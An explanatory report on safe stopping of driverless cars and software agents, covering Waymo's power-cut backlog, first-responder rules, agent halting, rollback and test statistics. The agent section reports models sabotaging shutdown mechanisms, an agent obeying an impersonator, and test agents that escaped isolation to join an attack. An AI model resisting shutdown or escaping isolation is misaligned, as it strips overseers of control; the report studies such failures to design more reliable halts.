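As the power cut continued, Waymo suspended its service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It then began sending the whole fleet an update that tells cars about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". Waymo apologised at the hearing, and SFCTA reports that the company had also given its emergency hotline staff more training and set up a system to handle the most urgent problems first. City officials complained that Waymo was slow to respond to them, taking almost an hour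 in one case.

Waymo declined to say at the hearing how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many remote operators it had per car, or when it would increase its capacity. Without this information, nobody outside the company can calculate whether the same backlog would form again.

### How a queue grows

An invented example shows how such a calculation works. A company has 20 remote operators, each of whom takes 30 seconds to deal with a request, so together they handle 40 requests a minute. On a normal day, requests are rare enough for an operator to answer almost at once. Then the power fails, and for 10 minutes 100 requests arrive every minute. The backlog grows by 60 a minute and reaches

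(100 − 40) × 10 = 600 requests.

If no more requests arrive after that, the operators need another 600 / 40 = 15 minutes to clear the backlog. Anyone testing a single car would have seen a 30-second stop. In the power cut, if the operators answer requests in order, the average car waits 7.5 minutes and the last one waits 15 minutes.

The 1,000 cars in this example wait a total of 7,500 minutes. At the invented rate used earlier for a car standing in a traffic lane, 0.0001 collisions per minute, one power cut would lead to 0.75 expected collisions.

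The result is very sensitive to the number of requests:

| Change | Largest backlog | Time to clear it after the surge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 15 minutes |
| 50% more operators | 400 | 6.7 minutes |
| Half as many requests | 100 | 2.5 minutes |
| 60% fewer requests | 0 | None |

Halving the requests removes five sixths of the backlog, because only requests above the operators' capacity have to wait. This supports Waymo's decision to let its cars cross more dark signals without sending a request, provided they cross safely.

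The calculation is optimistic because it leaves out any further requests that waiting cars cause. If each waiting car blocks enough traffic to produce one new request for every 20 minutes it waits, the backlog reaches about 780 by the end of the 10 minutes, and the waiting cars generate 39 new requests a minute. The operators can handle 40, so the queue barely shrinks at first, and clearing it takes about 72 minutes instead of 15. If the surge lasts 11 minutes, the backlog reaches about 880 and generates 44 requests a minute. The operators cannot catch up with that unless the company frees the cars in some other way or runs out of cars that can get stuck.

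This is the common cause failure of the two identical valves on a larger scale. Engineers can test a thousand cars one at a time and find that each gets help within 30 seconds, but the cars all share operators, a phone network and streets. When one event makes them all request help at once, engineers can infer little from the individual tests about how long the cars will wait.

Other resources run out too. Parking 1,500 cars at 6 metres each takes 9 kilometres of free kerb. Kröger and Brettin studied privately owned cars but note that a road shoulder may not have room for several vehicles from a fleet. If each retrieval takes 45 minutes, 10 crews need seven rounds, or 5 hours 15 minutes, to retrieve 63 cars, and longer if the crews are stuck in the same traffic.

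A company can't count on firefighters or police to move its stranded cars, because the event that strands the cars may also be keeping those crews busy. Waymo and the city agreed at the hearing that the company relied too much on first responders to remove its cars. An approver should therefore not count emergency crews when calculating whether a company has enough people to clear a street, even though those crews need to know how to move a car that is in their way.

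### New rules for first responders

On 8 July 2026, the head of the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, sent an open letter to developers of driverless cars, saying the agency had found a "clear pattern" of such cars interfering with first responders (NHTSA, 2026). Some had driven into active emergency scenes or blocked ambulances and firefighters, and others had failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones. The agency rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases", called the failure to handle them a "functional insufficiency", and said it would meet with developers by the end of the month. The letter set no time limits or technical requirements, but according to the accompanying press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, the agency had begun drafting its first major safety guidance for developers since 2017.

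California had already written some. It adopted new regulations in April, and Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of technology policy, dates the start of the emergency provisions to 1 July. For driverless test cars below about 4.5 tonnes, California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires manufacturers to certify that:

- staff answer a dedicated emergency phone line within 30 seconds
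- first responders beside a car can reach staff within 30 seconds through a two-way voice device
- those staff have "situational awareness" of the car
- staff can immobilise the car, move it as a first responder directs or let the first responder move it.

Emergency officials can also send an electronic message marking out an emergency geofence, an area that driverless cars must leave or avoid. The manufacturer then has two minutes to pass the order to its fleet.

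These rules address all four checks in the table at the start of this section, though unevenly. An inspector can easily time a phone call, but an answer within 30 seconds doesn't mean the car is out of the ambulance's way. The two-minute limit applies only to sending an order, which a validity check can confirm. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) adds that cars already inside the area must exit, but gives no deadline. A car stuck at a dark junction behind three others may receive the order within seconds and still be unable to leave. A better measure would be the time until the last car leaves the area.

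California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* also covers the period after a stop. To offer a driverless service to the public, a manufacturer must describe how it will deal with a car that has reached a minimal risk condition, including who is responsible for what. The description must also cover a failed or degraded communications network. Manufacturers must monitor their cars over a redundant network. The DMV collects data on immobilised vehicles and can restrict a company's fleet size when public safety requires it. In the queue example, halving the fleet would halve the number of requests and cut the largest backlog from 600 to 100.

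Under Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025, Texas also requires companies to get authorisation before running driverless vehicles commercially and to give the state a plan for how first responders should deal with them. The plan can include whom a firefighter should call, but the state can't tell from it how long the call will take when hundreds of cars need help.

On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo cars drove into a freeway construction zone in California, and the next day another tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the state's DMV used its power to restrict operations on 11 November, banning the company's driverless cars from freeways. The DMV called the repeated incursions into construction zones an "imminent hazard to public safety".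 Waymo said the construction zone incidents had involved no injuries or collisions, and suspended freeway rides in all its markets.

Waymo had tried to fix this problem before. It stopped freeway service in May, partly because its cars had tried to drive through construction sites, recalled 3,800 vehicles in June and returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. More operators would not prevent such incidents if the cars failed to detect that they needed help. Brettin and colleagues say more generally that a driving system may leave the conditions it was designed for without detecting this, in which case it starts neither a fallback nor a request for help.

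### When asking for help is worth the wait

The case for keeping people involved is strongest when the car may have misjudged its own situation. In the Cruise crash, the software moved the car with a pedestrian underneath, although her legs were visible on camera. A car that checks its own recovery could repeat the error. Markey, who wants stricter oversight of remote assistants, accepts that they may be an important safety backup. Kröger and Brettin consider outside help indispensable while automated cars are becoming established. Some tasks, such as towing a car with a broken axle, need someone on the street.

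But people are slow and limited in number, and a fleet can become too large for them to handle. Kröger and Brettin find it paradoxical that a technology meant to remove human error depends on a human to rescue it. They think cars could eventually check their own condition and plan their return to traffic, though this would be expensive and some uncertainty would remain. Such cars would also keep working when the phone network failed.

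The queue example suggests dividing the work between the software and operators according to how long help takes, because the car stands in traffic while it waits. At a risk of 0.0001 collisions a minute, a 30-second stop adds 0.00005 expected collisions, or 1 in 20,000. During the surge, the average stop lasts 8 minutes, including the operator's 30 seconds, and adds 0.0008, or 1 in 1,250. Suppose that without help the software would cause a collision at 1 in 5,000 dark junctions, and that operators catch every such mistake. Asking is then safer on a normal day but more dangerous during the surge, even before counting delayed ambulances.

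A car that has hit a pedestrian and lost track of them should stay where it is, however long the queue is, and its request should go to the front. If tests have shown that a car crosses safely enough at a dark traffic light, the company could send it an estimate of the current wait and let it cross without confirmation when the wait is long.

The situations that cars most need to handle on their own are therefore those likely to affect many of them at once, such as power cuts, floods and network failures. Remote operators can then concentrate on isolated problems, where a second opinion is most useful and the queue is short. The company still needs spare operators, because its fleet will eventually meet a widespread problem that the designers did not foresee. If it is short of operators when this happens, it can suspend new trips early, while most of its cars can still reach a parking space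 without help.

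## Software agents that act on outside services

A stopped driverless car stays where it is, but a halted software agent may leave work running on other people's computers. A typical agent combines a language model with an ordinary program. The model writes a request, such as "pay the hotel", and the program, which holds the passwords and digital keys, sends it to the hotel's booking service. If someone halts the agent a second later, the hotel still takes the payment. Emails the agent has sent stay in recipients' inboxes, and a job it started on a rented server keeps running and adding to the bill.

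In these cases, the handler is an outside service. The agent's owner can't proof-test the hotel's computers, and usually learns what they did only from their replies. If a reply goes missing, the owner may not know whether there is anything to undo.

### Where someone can halt an agent

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study, identifies six places where someone can halt a running agent. Different companies usually control them, and a halt at any one of them is incomplete.

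| Place | Who usually controls it | What a halt there leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Model provider | Outside services may still carry out instructions that the model has already issued. |
| Connections to tools and services | Company using the agent | The program may retry, or reach the same result through another tool. |
| The program's server | Company using the agent, or its cloud provider | The program can start again elsewhere. |
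| The model's servers | Model provider | The program keeps running, and its earlier requests stand. |
| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Export controls restrict who can acquire processors, not what runs on them. |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Outside effects remain, and the power cut may corrupt the logs needed to trace them. |

These halts don't recall a message, reverse a payment or restore a changed record. Some also make recovery harder. If the owner cancels the agent's key to the hotel's booking service, the agent can't make another payment, but it also can't look up or cancel the first one. A separate recovery program should have its own key that allows lookups and cancellations but no purchases.

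Telling the model to stop is not enough. In experiments that Perez describes, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. Most became more likely to do so when the instruction to allow shutdown moved from the user's message to the system prompt, the standing instructions that are supposed to take priority. These situations were artificial, and in a test built from realistic, harmless scenarios, models resisted shutdown about 16% of the time. Agents can also obey too readily. One shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. The stop command should therefore go to the program that holds the access keys, and that program should check who sent it.

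### The legal duty to halt "in a safe state"

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires companies that provide high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to build in a way to stop them. Under Article 14(4)(e), the people who oversee such a system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". Perez points out that the Act doesn't define a safe state or explain how to reach one. The Act also gives no public authority the power to use the button.

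Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stopping requirements in only seven, from the EU, California, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Three of the seven provide for halting a running system, and the others mostly provide for suspending a service or someone's right to use it. None of the forty specifies the order of steps in a shutdown, and the only rule on what to preserve is a Chinese requirement that providers store the relevant records.

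Thirteen of the forty are US state laws on companion chatbots, none of which requires a stop. Counting them as one entry would change the proportion to seven out of 28. By either count, a company building an agent will have to write most of its own definition of a safe halt.

For an agent that books trips, the definition might require the following within 30 minutes of a halt, and until a person decides what to do next:

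- The traveller has both a flight and a hotel, or neither.
- Every payment request has a confirmed result, or a named person has taken charge of it.
- No running or scheduled job can buy, cancel or send anything for the trip.
- The traveller has a list of what the agent has booked, what it has paid and what remains uncertain.

A stopped program meets none of these conditions by itself.

### A hotel payment with no reply

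Suppose an agent has booked a $400 flight and sends a $300 payment to a hotel, but the connection fails before the hotel replies. The agent could pay again, cancel the hotel booking, or give up on the trip and cancel the flight. The right action depends on whether the hotel processed the payment.

| What happened | Pay again | Cancel the hotel | Cancel the flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request never arrived. | The traveller gets one room, as planned. | There is nothing to cancel. | The traveller has neither booking. |
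| The payment went through, but the reply was lost. | The traveller pays $600 for two rooms. | This works if the agent can identify the booking without a confirmation number. | The traveller has a room but no flight. |
| The request is waiting in a queue. | The traveller may pay for two rooms. | The hotel finds no booking, then takes the payment afterwards. | The traveller may get a room but no flight. |
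| The hotel refused the payment. | The hotel probably refuses again. | There is nothing to cancel. | The traveller has neither booking. |

The agent receives no reply in any of the four cases, so it can't tell them apart, and no fixed rule for retrying or cancelling is safe. These cases are rare for one traveller but common for a large company. If a company sends 100,000 hotel payments a day and loses 0.1% of the replies, it won't know whether 100 of the payments went through. If 60 of them did, automatic retries would charge 60 people twice, for a total of $18,000 a day in duplicate charges. If the agent instead treated every missing reply as a failed payment and cancelled the flights, those 60 people would have a hotel room but no flight.

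The agent first has to find out what happened. A request identifier, a unique code attached to the payment, makes this much easier:

1. Before sending the payment, the program generates the identifier and saves it where a crash can't erase it.
2. It sends the payment with the identifier and an expiry time, say 2 minutes later. The hotel rejects the request if it arrives after that.
3. If no reply comes, the program records the result as unknown and makes no more purchases for the trip.
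4. After the request has expired, the program asks the hotel what happened to that identifier.
5. If the hotel has a booking, the program saves the confirmation number, and can then keep or cancel the room. If the hotel refused or never received the request, the program treats the room as unbooked. If it can't get an answer, it passes the case to a person.

The agent waits in the fourth step because "no record" may only mean that the request is still in a queue. If the two companies' clocks can differ by a minute, the hotel might accept the request up to 3 minutes after the agent sent it. If the hotel then needs 30 seconds to process it, the agent has to wait at least 3.5 minutes before "no record" is good evidence that no booking exists or will appear. The limits on clock difference and processing time are environment assumptions about a company that the agent's owner doesn't control.

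Some hotels do not support identifiers or lookups. The owner can then search by name and date, look for a pending charge on the card, or phone the hotel. These methods are slower and can mislead. For example, a $300 charge might be for another room the traveller booked separately.

### What each recovery method can reach

Developers have several ways to repair or limit an agent's effects, but they work on different things.

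| Method | What it can reach | What it can't reach |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring a checkpoint | The agent's own memory and its place in the task | Payments, messages and bookings at outside services |
| Compensation in reverse order | Bookings, orders and records that the service allows someone to cancel or correct | Emails that someone has read, fees, and deleted data with no copy |
| Staging | Effects that are still waiting for approval | Effects already released, and actions that can't wait |
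| Request identifiers | Duplicate requests to services that check the identifier | The first request, and services that ignore identifiers |

Few researchers have built ways to undo an agent's actions. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, surveyed 435 works related to agents with lasting memory and found some form of rollback in only 27. That count combines restoring an agent's stored data, undoing a half-finished task and reversing an effect on the outside world. The survey describes the last of these as even rarer.

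A checkpoint is a saved copy of the agent's state. Restoring one from before a hotel payment can make matters worse, because the agent then has no record of the payment and may pay again. The log of outside effects should therefore be kept separate, so that restoring the checkpoint doesn't erase it.

Compensation means taking a new action to counteract an earlier one that cannot be erased. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed *sagas*, which split a long transaction into small steps, each with its own compensating action. If a step fails, the software compensates for the completed steps, normally starting with the most recent.

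When one step depends on another, the order in which the agent undoes them matters. Suppose the agent books a flight and then uses the flight's booking number to get a discounted airport transfer. If it cancels the flight first, the transfer company may no longer accept the number, leaving the agent unable to cancel the transfer. Even in the right order, compensation doesn't return everything to its earlier state. If the airline keeps $50 of the $400 fare and the same seat now costs $480, the traveller has lost $50 and may not be able to afford the original trip.

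Staging holds back an action's effect until a person or system approves it. An email can wait in an outbox, a bank transfer can wait before settlement, and a deleted file can stay recoverable for a month. Perez recommends that the law require such delays for specified actions, but only where the possible harm justifies them and the delay isn't itself dangerous. The software that authorises an agent's actions has to support staging. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that "allow" and "deny" are too few options, and adds others such as pausing, deferring and asking a person.

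The agent could reserve the trip's flight and room without paying, and pay only when it has both reservations. This would prevent most half-booked trips, but a reply could still go missing if the connection failed between the two payments.

Request identifiers make repeated requests harmless if the service saves each identifier with its result. When the same identifier arrives again, the service returns the saved result instead of charging the card again. The service has to keep identifiers for longer than any agent might retry, and the agent has to reuse its saved identifier even after a restart, because generating a new one will lead to a second charge.

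After a halt, repeating a booking request is the wrong action even if the repeat can't create a second booking. If the first request never reached the hotel, the repeat buys a room that the agent's owner may no longer want. The agent can look up whether the booking exists without risking a purchase.

### Robust Agent Compensation

Writing the recovery steps for a saga by hand is difficult when a language model chooses each action as it goes, because the developer doesn't know the order in advance. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, presented a system in May 2026 that builds the recovery plan from a log. RAC intercepts every call that the agent makes to a tool and records its inputs and result. If a call fails, RAC does the following:

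1. It retries if the error looks temporary.
2. It asks a language model to find another tool for the same purpose.
3. If that fails too, it undoes the agent's completed actions in reverse order.
4. It tells the agent what it has undone, so that the agent doesn't, for example, charge a fee for a change that no longer exists.

To undo a call, RAC needs the name of the tool that reverses it and the information to pass to that tool. Cancelling a flight, for example, requires the confirmation number from the booking. Developers can specify the reversing tool and its inputs in the agent's settings or in the tool description. Otherwise a language model has to infer them.

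Perera and colleagues compared RAC with a plain agent, an agent with written instructions for recovery, and SagaLLM, a system that uses a language model to plan the whole task in advance. On simulated customer service tasks for airlines, shops and telecom companies, RAC succeeded in 97% to 100% of cases, about the same as SagaLLM. The plain agent succeeded in 82% of airline tasks, 90% of shop tasks and 45% of telecom tasks. Declining a task without leaving side effects also counted as success, which raises the scores of cautious systems. On the telecom tasks, RAC completed 99% of the work, while SagaLLM completed 2% and mostly declined the rest.

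The systems differed more when failures were unexpected. Perera and colleagues wrote three tasks with failures that the instructions did not mention, and ran each system on each task three times. RAC handled eight of its nine runs, SagaLLM four, the agent with recovery instructions three, and the plain agent none. SagaLLM often got stuck making new plans. However, Perera and colleagues had to repair its published code, which didn't work, so its original developers might have got better results.

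The task most relevant to outside services was a group booking, in which the agent had to book flights for three people. The third booking always failed, so the agent had to cancel the first two. RAC succeeded in two of three runs with one language model and in none of three with a more advanced one, GPT-5.4. None of the other systems succeeded with GPT-5.4 either. Perera and colleagues think hallucinations caused the worse results. In these runs, RAC relied on the language model to find the cancellation tools. It might do better if a developer specified which tool cancels which action, but the study doesn't report that test for the group booking.

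If RAC can't find a compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. This is sensible for a command that prints text on a screen but wrong for an email or a bank transfer. The recovery could then appear complete even though the money is gone. Perera and colleagues leave this problem for future work and suggest asking the user. Developers could already reduce the risk by labelling each tool as harmless, reversible or irreversible, and by requiring approval for any tool without a label.

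RAC's published procedure also has no separate status for a call whose result is unknown because no reply arrived. It records calls as pending, completed, failed or compensated. If RAC treats a missing reply from the hotel as a temporary error, it will retry the call, and the hotel may charge twice. If the retries also fail, RAC undoes the actions recorded as completed, which may not include a hotel payment that went through without a reply.

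### Blocking a repeat when the result is unknown

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a layer of software between an agent and its tools that handles missing replies. Before calling an outside service, the layer saves a record of what it is about to do and reserves the permission and budget for it. After the call, it records the result as committed, failed or unknown.

When the system restarts after a crash, it uses these records to decide what to do. If it can establish that the call never began, it releases the permission and the agent may try again. If the call may have begun and there is no confirmed result, the result stays unknown and the system does not repeat the call. A timeout doesn't count as evidence that nothing happened. An unknown result also uses up the permission, so an agent with approval for one $300 payment can't use the same approval for a second.

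A developer can add a procedure that requests a receipt from the service. If the receipt shows what happened, the system updates its record. Otherwise, it can mark the whole task as "needs attention" and wait for a person.

Zhang tested the recovery by crashing the software at six points before, during and after a call, while a simulated service kept its own record of the requests it received. The system passed all six tests, which required that at most one request reach the service. In 12 further runs with a real language model, it made no duplicate calls. One task was to refund part of a customer's order, using a request identifier, and then read the order back to check it. These results are good evidence that the blocking works, but the outside services were simulations that Zhang controlled, and a real hotel might lose the receipt or send a wrong one.

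Agent libOS prevents a second payment but doesn't reverse the first. Zhang treats compensation as a new action that needs its own permission and record. This is the right approach for the trip, because the airline may not respond to a cancellation request either, and the agent would then have to check whether the request arrived.

The drawback is that people must deal with blocked tasks. If the company with 100 unknown results a day can settle 95 by lookup, its staff have five left to investigate. Without lookups, they would have to investigate all 100, which would take nearly 17 hours at 10 minutes each. If a hotel chain's network fails on a busy evening, thousands of unknown results could arrive at once, much like the requests from Waymo's stalled cars.

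### When the rollback itself fails

Cancelling a booking can fail, just as making one can, and a log that shows "cancelled" before the cancellation has finished will hide the failure. In *Audit-First Rollback Semantics for Safety-Critical Deployment Pipelines*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in software that installs updates on a robot arm. The software first runs a new version on trial. If something goes wrong, it tries to restore the old version, and it writes the final record only after that attempt. The record is "rolled back" if the attempt ran without an error, and "failed" if it didn't. Staff who see "failed" know that the robot may still have the new version and that a person has to repair it.

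Qin and colleagues caused 1,200 failures at 12 points in the process. Half the trials used this method, and half used a version that recorded a failure without attempting a rollback. The final record was consistent with the installed software in all 600 trials with the method and in 200 of the 600 without it. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that much of this difference follows from the design of the comparison, since a version that never attempts a rollback can't restore anything.

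The 600 successes also include 200 trials in which the rollback failed and the new version stayed installed. They count as successes because the record correctly stated that a person needed to intervene. The method produced an accurate record every time, but it restored the old version in only 400 trials. If the operating system kills the program after the rollback but before the final record, the program cannot write that record. Qin and colleagues did not test this gap in the method.

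For the trip, too, the agent should cancel the flight first and record the cancellation afterwards. But the absence of an error is weaker evidence from an airline than from a program on the same computer. The airline's service may accept a cancellation request and reject it an hour later because the fare was non-refundable. The agent should therefore record the flight as cancelled only after it has looked up the booking again and found it cancelled, and record the refund as complete only when the money is back on the card.

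If the cancellation fails, a useful record for the person who takes over would include the booking number, the amount, the actions the agent has tried and any deadline, such as free cancellation until 6 p.m. A record containing only "failed" could leave that person searching through logs until the deadline has passed.

### Shutdowns that start something

Halting one program can make another one start. Many systems include a job that monitors a regular signal, called a heartbeat, and acts when the signal stops. Suppose the travel agent sends a heartbeat every minute, and a backup server starts a replacement after 5 minutes of silence. If the owner halts the agent at 2:00 because it is buying the wrong tickets, a copy starts at 2:05 with the same instructions and access to the card.

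When the travel agent's backup loses its signal, it makes more purchases, whereas the spring on the storage tank's valve closes the inlet, which is the safe action for the tank. Perez describes proposals for processors that would similarly stop running unless a manufacturer or regulator kept renewing their authorisation.

Staging can create the same problem. If an outbox sends each email after 10 minutes unless someone objects, halting the agent doesn't stop the emails, and the agent's owner may not realise that any are waiting. The outbox should hold its messages when the agent stops. An agent may also schedule jobs on its own, perhaps to warn a customer if the agent falls behind, so its owner needs a list of jobs from the scheduling software and not only from the agent.

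The order of the shutdown therefore matters:

1. Block new purchases, messages and jobs, but leave lookups available.
2. Disable any job that would react to the agent's silence.
3. Stop the agent and the jobs that it started.
4. Look up every unknown result, and use the recovery program to cancel whatever needs cancelling.
5. Check that nothing has restarted.

Blocking purchases comes first because the agent could keep spending while the other jobs are being found. If the owner has to stop the agent immediately, they have to disable the backup within its 5-minute delay.

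A list of one agent's jobs may still omit other agents that need to be stopped. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a security test found a way to exchange messages, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Stopping one agent and its jobs would have left the others running. The agents communicated through a shared store of software components, which Perez notes is another place to intervene, in addition to his original six.

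Someone then has to confirm that the related work has ended. The EU AI Act requires companies to notify one another and the authorities about a dangerous system, but Perez found that it doesn't require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped running. An independent program or team could do this by checking the job scheduler, the list of active servers, the agent's keys and the card account, without relying on the agent's own log. Like any outcome check, this one should be able to report that the result is unknown.

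The verifier also has to keep checking for long enough. If the backup waits 5 minutes after the halt and takes 2 more to start, a copy will be running after 7 minutes, but a check after 1 minute will find nothing. A job scheduled for midnight won't appear in a list of running programs before then, so the verifier has to read the schedule too.

The verifier may still miss a job on a server it doesn't know about. The owner can make such jobs easier to find by giving each agent its own keys and requiring every job it starts to use keys derived from them. Any later use of those keys would show that a job is still running, and cancelling them would cut off all the jobs that rely on them. Cancelling the keys won't stop a job that has copied the card number and pays the hotel directly, so the verifier should keep watching the card account after every known job has ended, and the owner should cancel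 the card if an unexplained charge appears.

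## Testing the whole chain and judging the safety case

Checking a fallback's software, brakes and recovery crews separately can miss a failure that appears only when they work together. Matternet's drone in Zurich released its parachute as designed, but the drone's frame then cut the cord. A whole-chain test runs from the moment an engineer introduces a fault until somebody has dealt with the result, for example by towing a stopped robotaxi to its depot.

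Few companies can run thousands of such tests, so they combine a small number with cheaper tests of the parts. They then have to explain in a safety case what the combined results support. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### Where to introduce the fault

| Test | What the engineers do | What it can reveal | What it misses |
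|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Run the driving software in a modelled world and vary the fault, its timing and the traffic | Bad choices of action and rare combinations of events | Anything the model leaves out, such as a worn tyre |
| Hardware on a bench | Connect the car's real computers and brake controllers to a simulated road, then cut cables or delay signals | Slow restarts, shared power supplies, software that accepts bad readings | Tyres, weather and other people |
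| Track trial | Drive a whole car with soft dummy vehicles and pedestrians around it | Real stopping distances and resting positions | The behaviour of ordinary drivers |
| Drill with real operators | Stop cars without warning the staff on duty | Whether anyone answers, understands the scene and arrives in time | Scenes too dangerous to stage |

A test plan should include both cameras that stop sending images and cameras that freeze. If an engineer unplugs a camera, the software receives no images and can easily detect the loss. But if the camera freezes and keeps sending its last image, software that tests only for missing data will miss the fault.

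The timing of a fault matters too, because a steering fault before a lane change is a different problem from one halfway through it. Testing 20 faults at 100 moments during a manoeuvre takes 2,000 runs. Testing every pair of those faults, with each fault at any of the 100 moments, takes 190 × 100 × 100 = 1.9 million runs. That many may be feasible in a simulator but not on a test track, so engineers can use the simulator to find the few dozen worst cases and repeat those on the track.

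The repeats also test the simulator. If it predicts a stop in 41 metres and the real car needs 46, the other simulated stops are probably too short as well, and the engineers have to correct the model before relying on its results.

### A road-shoulder stop, from fault to tow

ISO 23793-2, the planned international standard for stopping on the road shoulder, is still a draft, but the published part of the series is a useful framework for testing such a stop. ISO (2024) includes a diagram of the states a car passes through, from automated driving through the manoeuvre, the minimal risk condition and a sustained standstill to manual driving. It also covers when a car may change from one type of manoeuvre to another. A tester can time each transition.

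In a hypothetical test, a car drives at 80 km/h along a track marked as a motorway. A van stands on the shoulder 200 metres ahead, and a soft dummy vehicle follows the car. An engineer cuts power to the car's front camera.

| Time after the fault | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.4 seconds | The software detects the loss. |
| 1 second | The car starts to brake and steer towards the shoulder. |
| 14 seconds | The car stops, about 33 metres short of the van. |
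| 16 seconds | A surveyed camera beside the track confirms that no part of the car is in the lane. |
| 70 seconds | A remote operator accepts responsibility for the stop. |
| 26 minutes | A recovery worker takes charge of the car. |

The testers use their own camera because the car's log would repeat any error in the car's estimate of its position. They should also run variations. Halfway to the shoulder, they could disable part of the steering and see whether the car stops in its lane instead. After the stop, they could disconnect the main battery and see whether the brake and hazard lights keep working until the recovery worker arrives.

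The UN rules adopted in June 2026 leave most such details to the manufacturer. According to Japan's representative, quoted in a meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service reporting than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers have to provide evidence from simulation, proving grounds and real roads. The guidance also covers confirmatory tests, which an authority can use to check this evidence. For the shoulder stop, the authority would learn most by choosing the fault, its timing and the van's position without telling the manufacturer in advance, because a car tested on one layout for months may do much worse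 on another.

### What to measure

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, a survey of robot safety, propose assessing a robot's ability to recover by injecting faults and recording how often its fallback succeeds and how long it takes. These two measures are necessary, but a company can score well on both while its cars frighten cyclists, stop ten times a day or wait hours for a tow. A fuller report would give:

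- **Success:** the share of trials in which every condition of the written safe state held by the deadline
- **Time to the safe state:** including the slowest trials and those that never reached it
- **Harm on the way:** collisions, near misses and emergency braking by other drivers
- **Frequency:** the number of fallbacks per million kilometres
- **Time until resolved:** from the stop until somebody takes charge or the car safely leaves

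Each measure can mislead without the others. Suppose a fleet needs 100 fallbacks a month and 90 succeed. The company then makes its software trigger fallbacks more readily, which adds 900 needless ones a month on quiet streets, all successful. The success rate rises from 90% to 99%, but ten of the needed fallbacks still fail each month.

Averages can hide failures too. If 95 cars stop after 12 seconds and five never stop, the average stopping time is still 12 seconds, because the five have no stopping time to include. If 95 stopped cars wait 10 minutes for help and five wait 3 hours, the average wait is 18.5 minutes, which matches neither group.

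Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, made a similar point when it asked NHTSA to have each crash report state whether the car had left its design conditions, suffered a relevant failure, started a fallback or used remote help. It also asked for the miles driven, because a count of crashes means little without them. For example, five failed fallbacks in 500,000 miles is a higher rate than 20 in 10 million.

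If near misses predict crashes, they can give earlier warning of danger than crashes do. At a UN meeting in October 2026, the European Commission presented tests of near-miss indicators on recorded driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. GlobalAutoRegs lists a score of 0.883 for the distance to the vehicle ahead. This means that when a crash was paired at random with a stretch of normal driving, the indicator ranked the crash as more dangerous about 88% of the time. A stopping robotaxi is in danger mainly from behind, so the equivalent indicator might be how hard the following driver has to brake, but somebody would first have to show that this predicts collisions.

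### How many trials are enough

Suppose that a fallback fails with probability *p* in each trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the fallback really failed 1% of the time, the probability of 300 trials without a failure would be 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049. Because this is below 5%, 300 clean trials support a failure rate below about 1% at 95% confidence. At the same confidence, *n* clean trials support an upper limit of about 3 / *n*, so a limit of 0.1% needs about 3,000 trials. At eight track trials a day, 300 trials take about 38 working days and 3,000 take 375.

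A single failure in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%. To support a limit of 1% with one failure, the testers need about 473 trials. They can't repair the fault, delete the failed trial and carry on counting, because the repair may have introduced a new fault. Unless they can show that the change leaves the earlier results valid, they have to start the count again.

Independence is the harder condition to meet. If engineers run 30 situations ten times each in a simulator that always gives the same result for the same situation, the 300 runs count as only 30 independent trials, and the limit rises from 1% to about 9.5%.

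As with the emergency stops discussed earlier, the situations must also resemble those in which the fleet falls back.

### Multiplying the links

A fallback has to succeed at every stage, so its overall success rate is the product of the rates for each stage. The table uses invented rates for a robotaxi. Each one applies only to cases in which every earlier stage succeeded.

| Stage | Success rate | Failures per 10,000 fallbacks needed |
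|---|---|---|
| The software detects the problem. | 0.99 | 100 |
| It chooses a suitable action. | 0.98 | 198 |
| The car carries the action out. | 0.999 | 10 |
| The stopping place is as safe as the software assumed. | 0.97 | 291 |
| Somebody retrieves the car in time. | 0.95 | 470 |

The overall rate is

0.99 × 0.98 × 0.999 × 0.97 × 0.95 ≈ 0.893.

About one fallback in nine fails, even though the car carries out its chosen action 99.9% of the time. Perfect brakes and steering would raise the overall success rate only to 89.4%, while halving the retrieval failures would raise it to 91.7%.

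The best place to spend money also depends on how bad each failure is, so an assessor needs to weight failures by harm as well as count them. A car that fails to brake may hit someone at full speed, while one that waits too long for a tow may cause no injury. If an execution failure does 100 times as much harm as a late retrieval, the 10 execution failures do about twice as much harm in total as the 470 late retrievals, and the company should improve the brakes after all.

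Testing each stage separately can provide the same statistical evidence as testing the whole chain. If each of the five stages passes 300 trials without a failure, the probability of that combined record is the overall success rate to the power of 300. This is also the probability of 300 clean trials of the whole chain, so both results support the same upper limit of about 1% on the failure rate.

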